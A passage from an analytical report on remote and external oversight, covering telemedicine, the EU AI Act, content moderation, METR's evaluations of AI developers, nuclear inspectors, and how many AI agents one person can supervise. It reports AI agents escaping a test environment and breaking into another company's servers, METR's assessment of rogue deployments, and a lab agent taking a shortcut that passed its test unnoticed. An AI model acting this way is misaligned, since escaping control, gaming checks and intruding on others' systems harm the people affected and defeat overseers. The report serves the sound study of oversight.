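Most of the programs were vulnerable to the first failure. TELESCOPE's doctors were absent at night and on weekends, and the doctors in the study by Thomas and colleagues waited for faxes. Giving remote doctors more authority would not have helped a patient who deteriorated while none of them was watching.

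Researchers know least about how often remote doctors see something worrying and keep quiet, which none of these studies counted. A doctor might hesitate because the bedside team may already be dealing with the problem, or because doctors who interrupt too often become a nuisance. When two teams share a patient, each may also assume that the other has taken charge. The monitoring technician who watched a patient's heart stop wondered whether the ward staff were already treating her.

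A remote overseer may lack permission to step in or may be ignored, and either problem can occur without the other. The German doctors had no power to decide, yet local practice changed after they spoke up. A doctor with full authority may order a drug that the bedside nurse never gives. Rewriting the rules can fix a lack of permission, but being ignored is a problem between people, and regular contact probably helps more with that than a policy document.

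### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses some of these failures for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, watch for anomalies and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse a decision, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The design should help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

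Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an organization that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. The requirement for authority rules out an overseer who can monitor the system but has no power to change what it does. Competence, training and support may make overseers less hesitant to step in.

The Act does not specify where overseers should sit, how many systems one person may watch, or how quickly other staff must respond to an overseer's warning. An organization could therefore appoint a well-trained overseer with a working stop button and still have managers who restart the system every time the overseer stops it.

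EU lawmakers postponed these duties in an amendment that took effect in July 2026. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The list does not include paying suppliers, so the duties probably won't cover the hospital group's invoice agents, but the group could adopt the same standard by contract.

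### Where the contractor loses payments

The contractor in the earlier example catches 60 percent of wrong payments but can only warn the hospital. Suppose the group traces what happened to 100 wrong payments and finds the following.

| What happened | Payments | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the contractor noticed | 15 | Show the supplier's history and recent bank changes |
| An employee had doubts but sent no warning | 10 | Stop penalizing false alarms, and allow "I can't tell" as an answer |
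| The payment left before the hospital answered | 9 | Let the contractor freeze payments |
| The hospital read the warning and paid anyway | 6 | Name a contact at each hospital, and record the reason for each refusal |
| The hospital stopped the payment | 60 | None needed |

With these numbers, the power to freeze payments would stop at most 15 more wrong payments, and only if nobody at the hospital could undo a freeze. Better information and a different attitude to false alarms could matter more. If a group gave the contractor full authority but changed nothing else, a quarter of the wrong payments would still go through, and the group might conclude that people abroad can't do the job.

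A temporary freeze is probably the best place to start. The contractor could hold any payment for one working day, after which someone at the hospital would have to decide whether to release it. A genuine supplier will rarely mind waiting a day, whereas the group may never recover money sent to a fraudster. Like a remote doctor with emergency powers, the contractor could act at once when delay would be harmful, while the hospital kept the final decision. For urgent supplies, the hospital would need to answer within hours.

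A remote doctor's order needs a nurse to carry it out, but software can enforce the contractor's freeze immediately, much as some AI developers can halt their systems centrally. Local staff could still resist in other ways. A ward manager who is tired of delays might ask the finance office to pay by hand, outside the system that the contractor watches. The finance director might also respond to complaints by reducing the contractor's powers, just as a bedside doctor can lower a remote team's level of authority. To prevent this, the contract could require head office to approve any such change.

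To find out which failure is most common without waiting for real fraud, the group could have the agents queue a few false invoices each month, payable to an account it controls. It could then record whether the contractor notices them, warns the hospital and gets an answer in time.

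## Whether overseers should work for the organization they oversee

The contractor abroad and an auditor from the health ministry are both "external" overseers, since neither is part of the hospital group. But the group pays the contractor, writes its instructions and can replace it, and has no such power over the auditor. The two therefore have very different incentives to report bad news.

Suppose the contractor's staff conclude that the group's own rule for accepting new bank details is unsafe. They would have to tell their client, the group, which might then hire a more agreeable firm. If the group ignored the warning, the contract would probably forbid the staff to tell anyone else. The auditor could put the warning in a public report and return the next year to see whether anything had changed.

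An overseer's employer therefore matters less than who can end the overseer's job, access or funding after an unwelcome finding, and whether the overseer is allowed to report it elsewhere. Companies that review posts for large social media platforms are in the contractor's position. Outside evaluators of AI developers are closer to the auditor's position.

### From a platform's rules to a reviewer's screen

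A social media company's policy staff decide what to forbid, such as threats or hate speech, and write detailed instructions for recognizing it. The company usually pays a vendor to apply those instructions. The vendor hires and trains reviewers to check a queue of posts that users or software have flagged. The reviewers leave each post up, remove it, or pass it to someone more senior. The company checks a sample of their decisions and holds the vendor responsible for the results.

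Reviewers have little time for each decision. In 2019 the journalist Casey Newton described a Phoenix site where the vendor Cognizant reviewed Facebook posts. A reviewer there made roughly 1,500 decisions a week, or about one every 84 seconds over 35 working hours. Auditors checked 50 or 60 of those decisions, and Facebook's target was 95 percent accuracy.

A sample that small makes for a noisy score. Suppose a reviewer really does get 95 percent of decisions right and an auditor checks 50 of them. The reviewer meets the target with at most two errors in the sample:

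Chance of meeting the target = 0.95⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹ + 1,225 × 0.05² × 0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 54 percent

So a reviewer whose true accuracy exactly meets the target would still miss it in 46 percent of weeks. Accuracy is also measured as agreement with the auditor, so a reviewer who recognizes a local insult that the auditor doesn't know could be marked wrong for a correct decision, and would learn to predict the auditor's decision instead of judging the post. The hospital group would create the same problem if it scored the contractor by how often a manager at head office agreed with it.

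### Reviewers who do not know the dialect

*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) reports on an 18-month study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organization. The study covered moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, which have between 10 million and 100 million speakers each. The researchers interviewed moderators, company representatives, activists and users, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users.

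Four vendors (Teleperformance, Majorel, Sama and Concentrix) dominated moderation in these languages. The researchers found that moderators were often overworked and underpaid, and spent long hours on disturbing posts with little psychological support. Vendors commonly had moderators from one country review posts from the whole region, including posts in dialects they did not speak, which led to many errors. Some moderators got English posts from around the world because they knew basic English.

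Living nearby isn't enough for a moderator to understand a post. Speakers of Maghrebi Arabic in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia use some of the same words with different meanings, so a Moroccan moderator may misread an Algerian post that an Algerian in Canada might read correctly. The Moroccan moderator lacks soft information about how Algerians talk, and living in the region is only a rough substitute for it.

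JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators posts in their native language. Elswah and colleagues found that users were largely satisfied with this approach, but could not tell whether it would work on a much larger platform. By contrast, some Quechua speakers chose to post in Quechua instead of Spanish because they had found that nobody moderated Quechua posts.

Local knowledge can also conflict with independence in content moderation. Most large platforms apply one set of rules worldwide, which ignores local meanings but makes it easier to resist a government that wants posts removed. TikTok adapts its rules on cultural matters to each region, but this sometimes hurts users who challenge local norms. A moderator who shares the majority's outlook may find a minority's complaint offensive for the same reason the majority does.

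These findings rest mostly on what moderators and users reported, and they can't show whether employees would have made fewer mistakes than contractors working on the same queue. This is difficult to study partly because the industry discourages its workers from talking to researchers. Reviewers at a vendor may know better than anyone which rules fail, but they can't change those rules or safely tell outsiders about them.

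### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Hatred of the Rohingya had been spreading on Facebook for years, and United Nations investigators later called the company's response slow and ineffective. In November 2018 Facebook acknowledged that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

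The main problem was that hardly anyone working for Facebook, as an employee or a contractor, could read the posts. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had only two Burmese-speaking reviewers in early 2015. Facebook tried to fix this partly by outsourcing, and by the time of the report it had about 60, who worked for the contractor Accenture in Kuala Lumpur. It still had no staff in Myanmar.

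Local civil society groups did understand the posts. In September 2017, some messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, while others warned Muslims about Buddhists. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, later said the company's systems had detected the messages. Six Myanmar groups replied in an open letter that they had found and reported the messages themselves, after they had already circulated for days.

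These groups noticed the danger, understood it and cared about it, but only Facebook could act. They were about as independent as an overseer can be, and could criticize the company in public. That criticism eventually helped bring in more reviewers, but it was far too slow to stop a message that was spreading that week.

### Would it help to employ the reviewers?

In 2020 Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern School of Business called on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter to stop outsourcing content moderation. He argued that their business depended on moderation, but that outsourcing helped them treat it as a marginal activity. He recommended that they hire the reviewers themselves, pay and care for them properly, and double their number.

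Barrett pointed out that Facebook's reviewers handled about three million flagged posts a day and that Zuckerberg had conceded an error rate of around one in ten, or about 300,000 mistakes a day. This is evidence against outsourcing only if employees would have made fewer mistakes. Some of the posts would also be hard for anyone to judge, and reasonable people disagree about them.

The reply to Barrett is that reviewers fail because of vague rules, too little time, poor pay and work in languages they don't speak natively, none of which depends on who employs them. A platform could hire all its reviewers directly and still give them only 84 seconds per review. It could also keep the vendor and write a contract that allows three minutes, pays for native speakers and scores reviewers on a larger sample. Uber directly employed its operator in Tempe, and she still did not keep watching the road.

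This reply seems mostly right about individual decisions, but Barrett has a better case about the rules, and a bad rule applied to thousands of posts does more damage than one reviewer's mistake. An employee who keeps seeing the same rule fail can message the person who wrote it, whereas a vendor's reviewer has to go through a manager whose firm wants to seem easy to work with. A good contract could include a direct channel to the policy staff, but the vendor would have little reason to ask for one.

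Software has meanwhile taken over much of the routine work. In August 2025, TikTok was cutting moderators' jobs in London and Berlin, and it reported that automation took down more than 85 percent of the content it removed for breaking its rules. Many of those removals were obvious spam and nudity, so the figure does not measure how many difficult decisions software makes. It also leaves out harmful posts that nobody removed.

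Job cuts are also a poor measure of what AI has replaced. In January 2025, Meta stopped searching automatically for less serious violations and began relying on users to report them. A platform that enforces fewer rules needs fewer reviewers, even if its software has not improved. When a platform ends a vendor's contract, the work may go to another vendor or stop altogether.

AI has improved a lot since 2025, so software may now handle posts that previously needed a person. The languages that Elswah and colleagues studied are probably the hardest for software, because there is little text in them to train a model on. The remaining reviewers are also least likely to know the dialect in those languages.

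### Three positions from which to watch an AI developer

This problem is harder at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because only they can see their strongest models and how their own staff use them, and much of what an overseer needs to know is secret for commercial or security reasons. An overseer of such a company can be an employee, an outsider with temporary access, or an outsider who sees only what the company publishes.

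| | Internal safety staff | Evaluators with temporary inside access | Evaluators who use published material |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | Whatever their jobs give them access to, every day | What the company agrees to show them | Company reports and public models |
| What they may publish | What their employer permits | Their conclusions, often with redactions | Anything |
| What the company can do if it dislikes their work | Dismiss them | End the access or not renew it | Publish less |

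The last group has the most freedom but the least information. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which METR saw in a fuller private version, shows how much this group can miss. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

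Nothing in the public version was strictly false, but a reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" might reasonably have guessed 1.3 or 1.5 and could not have found out otherwise. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar gap in the data on models in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once the company's unreleased models are included.

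### What METR found at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's work at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR wanted to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving and how much of that was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the project. They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

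METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

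| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |
| Growth of the index for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, across other reasonable ways to analyze it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth of the index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

A reader with only these figures could estimate almost anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling. METR chose an estimate of about a doubling, partly because of evidence it was not allowed to show. METR reports that Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of what might slow the research down.

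The company's reason is plausible, since a rival could learn from such details, but a company could give the same reason for hiding almost anything, and outsiders cannot check whether each redaction was necessary. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, so readers at least know what kinds are missing. Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself thinks the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

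Anthropic also dropped one part of the assessment halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The reason may have been harmless, such as the difficulty of classifying projects that serve both aims. Still, a bank can't stop its examiner from reviewing its loans. METR could only tell the public what had happened, and a moderation vendor could not have done even that.

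### Has METR been willing to object?

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once, even though it depends on the company for access, which might give it a reason to be lenient. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, and METR thought the sample, questions and framing made the survey weak evidence about overall risk. In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the company had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold by then.

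These objections show that METR can disagree with a company and still be invited back, but not how often it stayed silent. METR has been unusually frank about this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The report concluded that agents could plausibly have started small ones but could not have made them very hard to shut down, and it set out the terms on which the four companies took part.

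Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the raw text of their reasoning, and answered questions about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

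That is more editorial control than METR had under some earlier agreements. But any company could leave silently before approving its information for the report. Companies could also redact or anonymize facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions.

The silent exit is the most worrying of these terms because it can bias a report even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose six companies join such an exercise, METR finds serious problems at two, and those two leave. The public would read fairly reassuring findings about the other four and never learn that two had left. Nobody has reported that this happened in the pilot, but readers could not have told if it had. METR may have had to allow silent exits to get four competitors to take part in a first attempt. It presumably hopes that a company that has agreed once will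 find it harder to refuse stricter terms next time.

METR also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected its judgment calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. An evaluator whose access was guaranteed could have left out the same claims, but it would not have had to wonder whether including them would jeopardize its access the next year.

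### Access that the company can withdraw

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access. He compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR, on October 15. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic again kept the right to require some redactions.

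*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had already rejected the comparison with banks. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards that apply to accountants.

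The objection about authority is the strongest. A bank examiner has a legal right to enter and works for an agency that can punish the bank, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can only report what it finds. METR has some influence, because a company that expelled its evaluator would look as if it had something to hide. That may deter a company from expelling METR publicly, but it is less likely to stop one from quietly narrowing the next assessment.

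The social ties are harder to weigh. METR needs people who understand the newest models well, and most such people have friends at the companies that build them. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had turned down a job offer from the company. METR disclosed this and had a colleague who had no such conflict review that person's work. This resembles the disclosure rule for resident nuclear inspectors, except that METR wrote its own rule.

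Money seems to be less of a problem than access. Anthropic's stated criteria for independence include that evaluators hold no equity in the company. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could presumably survive losing any one company's free model use, but it could not replace the access. An evaluator can therefore be financially independent of a company and still depend on it for the access its work requires.

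Part of METR's value is also in what it finds out, which Gyges's criticism misses by treating METR as a check on the company. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In another short placement, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, did the same kind of testing at OpenAI, with a similar result. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, though METR has not verified this.

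If the vulnerabilities were new to the companies, their own staff had missed them. That doesn't prove that outsiders are better at finding them, because nobody gave an internal team the same three weeks and instructions. New reviewers find something in most systems. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

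Insiders and outsiders also depend on each other. An Anthropic employee started the collaboration on testing the company's monitoring. Employees know which systems look weak and whom to ask about them, and outsiders can say in public what employees are allowed to say only at work. It therefore matters whether employees can talk to evaluators without endangering their jobs.

### The firings at OpenAI

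In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its findings in late August. On October 1 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom the paper later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

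Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) gives OpenAI's first account. The company said its investigation had found that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust its work required. OpenAI did not identify the information or who had received it.

The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, without giving details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. In the letter, the researchers said he had taken care to remove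 sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI disputed this on October 9. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information.

Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without knowing what the three shared and what the policies allowed. Both sides may be describing the same events accurately, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing something that helps safety, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. A company with dangerous technology needs rules about who may share its secrets, and even METR handles confidential material under agreed procedures.

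The dismissals may affect other staff in the same way regardless of who is right about them. The researchers feared that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. An engineer who knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with an outside group may decide to tell the next evaluator as little as possible. Even an evaluator with full access to the files would then lose much of its soft information, such as which test everyone privately considers useless.

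This worry is plausible, but the effect hasn't been measured. OpenAI could reduce it, without conceding anything about the three, by publishing a list of the kinds of information staff may give an approved evaluator and protecting anyone who keeps to that list. The hospital group could similarly give its clerks a named person at the health ministry to whom they may always report a suspicious payment, even if the finance director disagrees.

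Unlike evaluators, employees also have the chance to change a system before it is finished. An evaluator who arrives for eleven weeks mostly studies decisions the company has already made. So the firings are a reason to protect internal safety staff rather than to replace them with outsiders.

### Inspectors who live by the plant but answer to the government

Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants have many of the advantages of both AI evaluators and internal safety staff. They have an insider's daily access, but a plant manager cannot dismiss them, shorten their stay or delete paragraphs from their reports. Their employer, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can also order a plant to shut down.

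By law, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees from the companies it licenses. Its resident inspectors, like moderation vendors, therefore get part of their funding from those they oversee, but a nuclear company cannot stop paying because it dislikes an inspector's findings. An AI developer could likewise fund its evaluators without controlling them if it paid into a common fund that someone else distributed.

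Rotation replaces experienced inspectors with ones who must learn the plant. If an inspector needs two years to learn a plant well, one who stays the full term spends 29 percent of it learning under a seven-year limit and 20 percent under a ten-year limit. The NRC's move from seven years to ten keeps experienced inspectors in place longer but risks more familiarity. With two inspectors at each plant, the agency can stagger their terms so that one of them always knows the plant well.

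Evidence that this combination works is hard to find. Every operating US plant has resident inspectors, so there are none without them to use as a comparison. Comparing the years before and after the program began does not help much either. The NRC extended the program at about the time of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which also led to changes in operators' training, control rooms and emergency plans. If plants became safer afterwards, any of these changes could be the reason.

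The arrangement has failed in at least one serious case. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the high-pressure coolant. The damage had developed over several years while resident inspectors were at the plant.

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the case in 2004. It found that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion, and that its inspectors had known of some signs of leaking acid without recognizing how much they mattered. The inspectors lived near the plant and answered to the government, but they lacked specific knowledge of what boric acid can do to a reactor lid.

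The NRC's independence from the plant's owner also did not remove all pressure to be lenient. In late 2001 the agency was worried about cracks in reactor lids and considered ordering Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. It accepted a compromise that let the plant run until February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the cost to the owner had influenced the decision. Officials much farther from the plant made that decision, not the resident inspectors.

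One bad case among dozens of plants can't show that resident inspectors do little good, because nobody can count the accidents they prevented. The evidence from banks gives some indirect support for resident inspectors, but it came from examiners who visited from an office. No study has tested whether living beside a plant adds any benefit beyond that of frequent visits.

Researchers could use the NRC's records to compare what outgoing and new inspectors find at the same plant, since inspectors leave on different dates, partly because of the time limit. If findings rise when the new inspector arrives, the old one may have become too familiar with the staff. If they fall and then recover over two years, the new inspector probably needed that time to learn the plant. Researchers would also have to track equipment failures, because a strict inspector can write up more problems without making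 the plant any safer.

Under its leaner inspection program, the NRC could also check whether inspectors find fewer problems in the reviews and interviews they move off-site. That comparison wouldn't show what would happen if the resident inspectors left, since they are staying.

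## How distance works when one team supervises many AI agents

A hospital group's invoice agent runs on a server that nobody in the group visits, so an overseer can't stand beside it as a nuclear inspector can beside a pump. A clerk in the hospital and a contractor abroad both follow the agent's work on a screen, but they may be at very different distances from it.

Part of that distance is the number of layers between the overseer and the agent's actions. Software can present the same payment as a full log, a summary, a dashboard figure or an alert, and each usually leaves out more than the one before. The rest is the overseer's distance from the task's purpose and from the people it affects. Someone who has never dealt with a glove supplier could read every line of the log and not notice anything odd about the payment.

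### From the full log to the alert

The fraudulent €48,000 glove payment might look like this at each layer.

| Layer | What the overseer would see |
|---|---|
| Full log | Every step, including the email with new bank details and the agent's decision to accept them |
| Summary | "Supplier details updated, payment of €48,000 queued" |
| Dashboard | One of 40 payments queued today, with no errors |
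| Alert | Nothing, unless somebody has written a rule about new accounts |

A contractor in another country who reads the log can oversee this payment more closely than a clerk two floors from the ward who watches the dashboard. The clerk's location helps only with facts the log doesn't record, such as half-empty boxes in the storeroom.

Reading every log is rarely practical. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take an average adult about half an hour to read.

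Nobody could read such logs live either. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which coding agents produced text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. If twelve agents wrote continuously at that rate, about 75 to 105 people would be needed to read along.

Overseers therefore depend on whoever decides what to leave out. Passi and Singh criticize many designs for displaying whatever the system can easily produce, such as a scrolling list of actions, rather than what a person needs to notice a failure. They also warn against asking the agent to explain itself, because its explanation can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

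### When one fly stood in for the group

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test coding agents on ordinary lab tasks. In one task, the agent had to use video data to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory averages each fly's speed first and then averages across the flies.

The agent instead picked one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the test's margin of error and looked correct. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

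Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Some programming languages number the first item in a list zero and others number it one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for the difference, every label shifts by one video frame, but the program still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

The lead researcher plotted the positions of the fly's left and right front legs instead of checking everything the agent did. The legs of a walking fly should alternate, so if the plot didn't show this, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This graph was also a summary, but it was useful because someone who understood the experiment had chosen it. It would not reveal a shift of one frame, though, because the two lines would still alternate.

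An invoice agent could make a mistake like the first one by checking one box in a delivery and assuming the other 19 matched. The total would be right in most months, so a central desk that saw only totals would have no reason to investigate. But someone who knew how the storeroom counts deliveries might ask where the number came from.

These are a few cases from one laboratory, whose staff were looking for flaws as part of their job. They show that an error can pass through every layer of summary, but not how often that happens or whether a reviewer without training in biology would have caught the same errors from the same records.

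### How many agents can one person cover?

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) proposed a formula for fan-out, the number of systems one person can supervise. The formula uses unattended time, which is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably after a person stops paying attention to it, and interaction time, which is how long the person then needs to get it going again.

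Fan-out = (unattended time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If an invoice agent works for 56 minutes before it has a question, and each question takes 4 minutes to answer, one person can answer 14 other agents while the first one works, for a total of 15. The five people on the desk could therefore cover 75 agents, more than the 60 that are running.

The 4-minute figure applies only if the person already knows the case. At a central desk, each question may come from a different hospital, so the person first has to find out what the agent was doing and how earlier dealings with the supplier went. If that takes another 3 minutes, each person can cover only nine agents.

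The desk's position gets much worse if one fault affects every agent. For example, a shared purchasing system might change its invoice format, causing each agent to get stuck after 16 minutes.

| Situation | Unattended time | Time per question | Agents per person | Agents five people cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person knows the case | 56 minutes | 4 minutes | 15 | 75 |
| The person must rebuild the context | 56 minutes | 7 minutes | 9 | 45 |
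| The same, during a shared fault | 16 minutes | 7 minutes | 3.3 | About 16 |

With 60 agents running, each person at the desk supervises twelve. At 7 minutes per question, answering one question from each agent takes 84 minutes. Without the fault, an agent works for 56 of those minutes, gets help for 7 and waits for 21. During the fault, it works for 16 minutes, gets help for 7 and waits for 61.

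Olsen and Goodrich divided interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what to do and giving the instruction. They thought understanding the situation probably limited fan-out most, however capable the robots were. Better invoice agents would ask fewer questions, but the remaining ones would presumably be harder and take longer.

### What the formula leaves out

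The formula gives a ceiling because it assumes that questions never bunch together. Even in the first row of the table, where five people supervise 60 agents, each hour's questions take four person-hours to answer. That keeps everyone busy 80 percent of the time, so some agents will have to wait when a few questions arrive together.

It also treats the time per question as fixed. Olsen and Goodrich's early experiments strongly suggested that this time grows with the number of robots, partly because it takes longer to find the one that most needs help.

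Software can choose what the overseer looks at, but simple methods have flaws. A guard whose screen cycles through the security cameras may miss a fast intruder. If the screen instead shows whichever camera detects the most movement, it will mostly show moving trees on a windy night. Similarly, payment staff who always checked the largest amounts first would see routine electricity bills first and €900 frauds last.

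People may not leave an agent alone for as long as it can safely run. Experiments by Olsen and Wood (2004) supported the basic equation, but *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots a person can handle. The paper separated how long a robot can run by itself from how long its operator thinks it can, and found that fan-out falls further below the ceiling as the gap between the two grows. An employee who checks each invoice agent every 24 minutes, when it could run for 56, would cover seven agents instead of 15.

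The assumption that matters most for oversight is that an agent stops or visibly slows down when it needs help. The agent that relied on one fly did neither. Fan-out measures how many agents a person can keep working, so an agent that never asks questions scores very well even if it is paying fraudsters. The hospital group could quickly raise its fan-out by setting the agents to ask less often, but its oversight would probably get worse.

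### Waymo's remote staff in a blackout

Waymo already runs something like the central desk on a much larger scale, with about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that about half of the assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

By Olsen and Goodrich's formula, one person can cover 43 cars only if the average car runs alone for at least 42 times as long as a request takes to handle. If a request took one minute, each car could ask for help about every 42 minutes. If that interval fell to ten minutes, each person could cover eleven cars, and 70 people could cover 770. These times are hypothetical because none of the companies that Senator Markey questioned disclosed how often their remote staff step in.

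On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that they created a backlog, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

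The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote in its account of a March 2026 hearing that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes as a result. Fortune reported at the time that Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city, so the SFCTA's figure may count some cars more than once. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for emergency crews.

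As with the shared fault in the invoice example, one cause made many cars need help at once. It isn't clear how many more staff would have prevented the backlog. Waymo's representatives declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators the company had relative to its operating fleet, or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic.

More staff may not have been the best remedy. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the incident was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so it mattered which car got help first.

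Smith also considered whether the cars had lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received. Based on Waymo's account, a backlog is more likely, but bad sorting is still possible. The company later told the hearing that it had created a system for prioritizing problems.

Waymo's other remedy was to send information about outages to the whole fleet, so that cars would cross dark intersections with fewer requests. A central team has an advantage here, because one answer can serve every car in the same situation. The invoice desk could likewise send all 60 agents one instruction about the new invoice format. But fewer requests also give people fewer chances to catch a car's mistakes.

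### People approve almost everything

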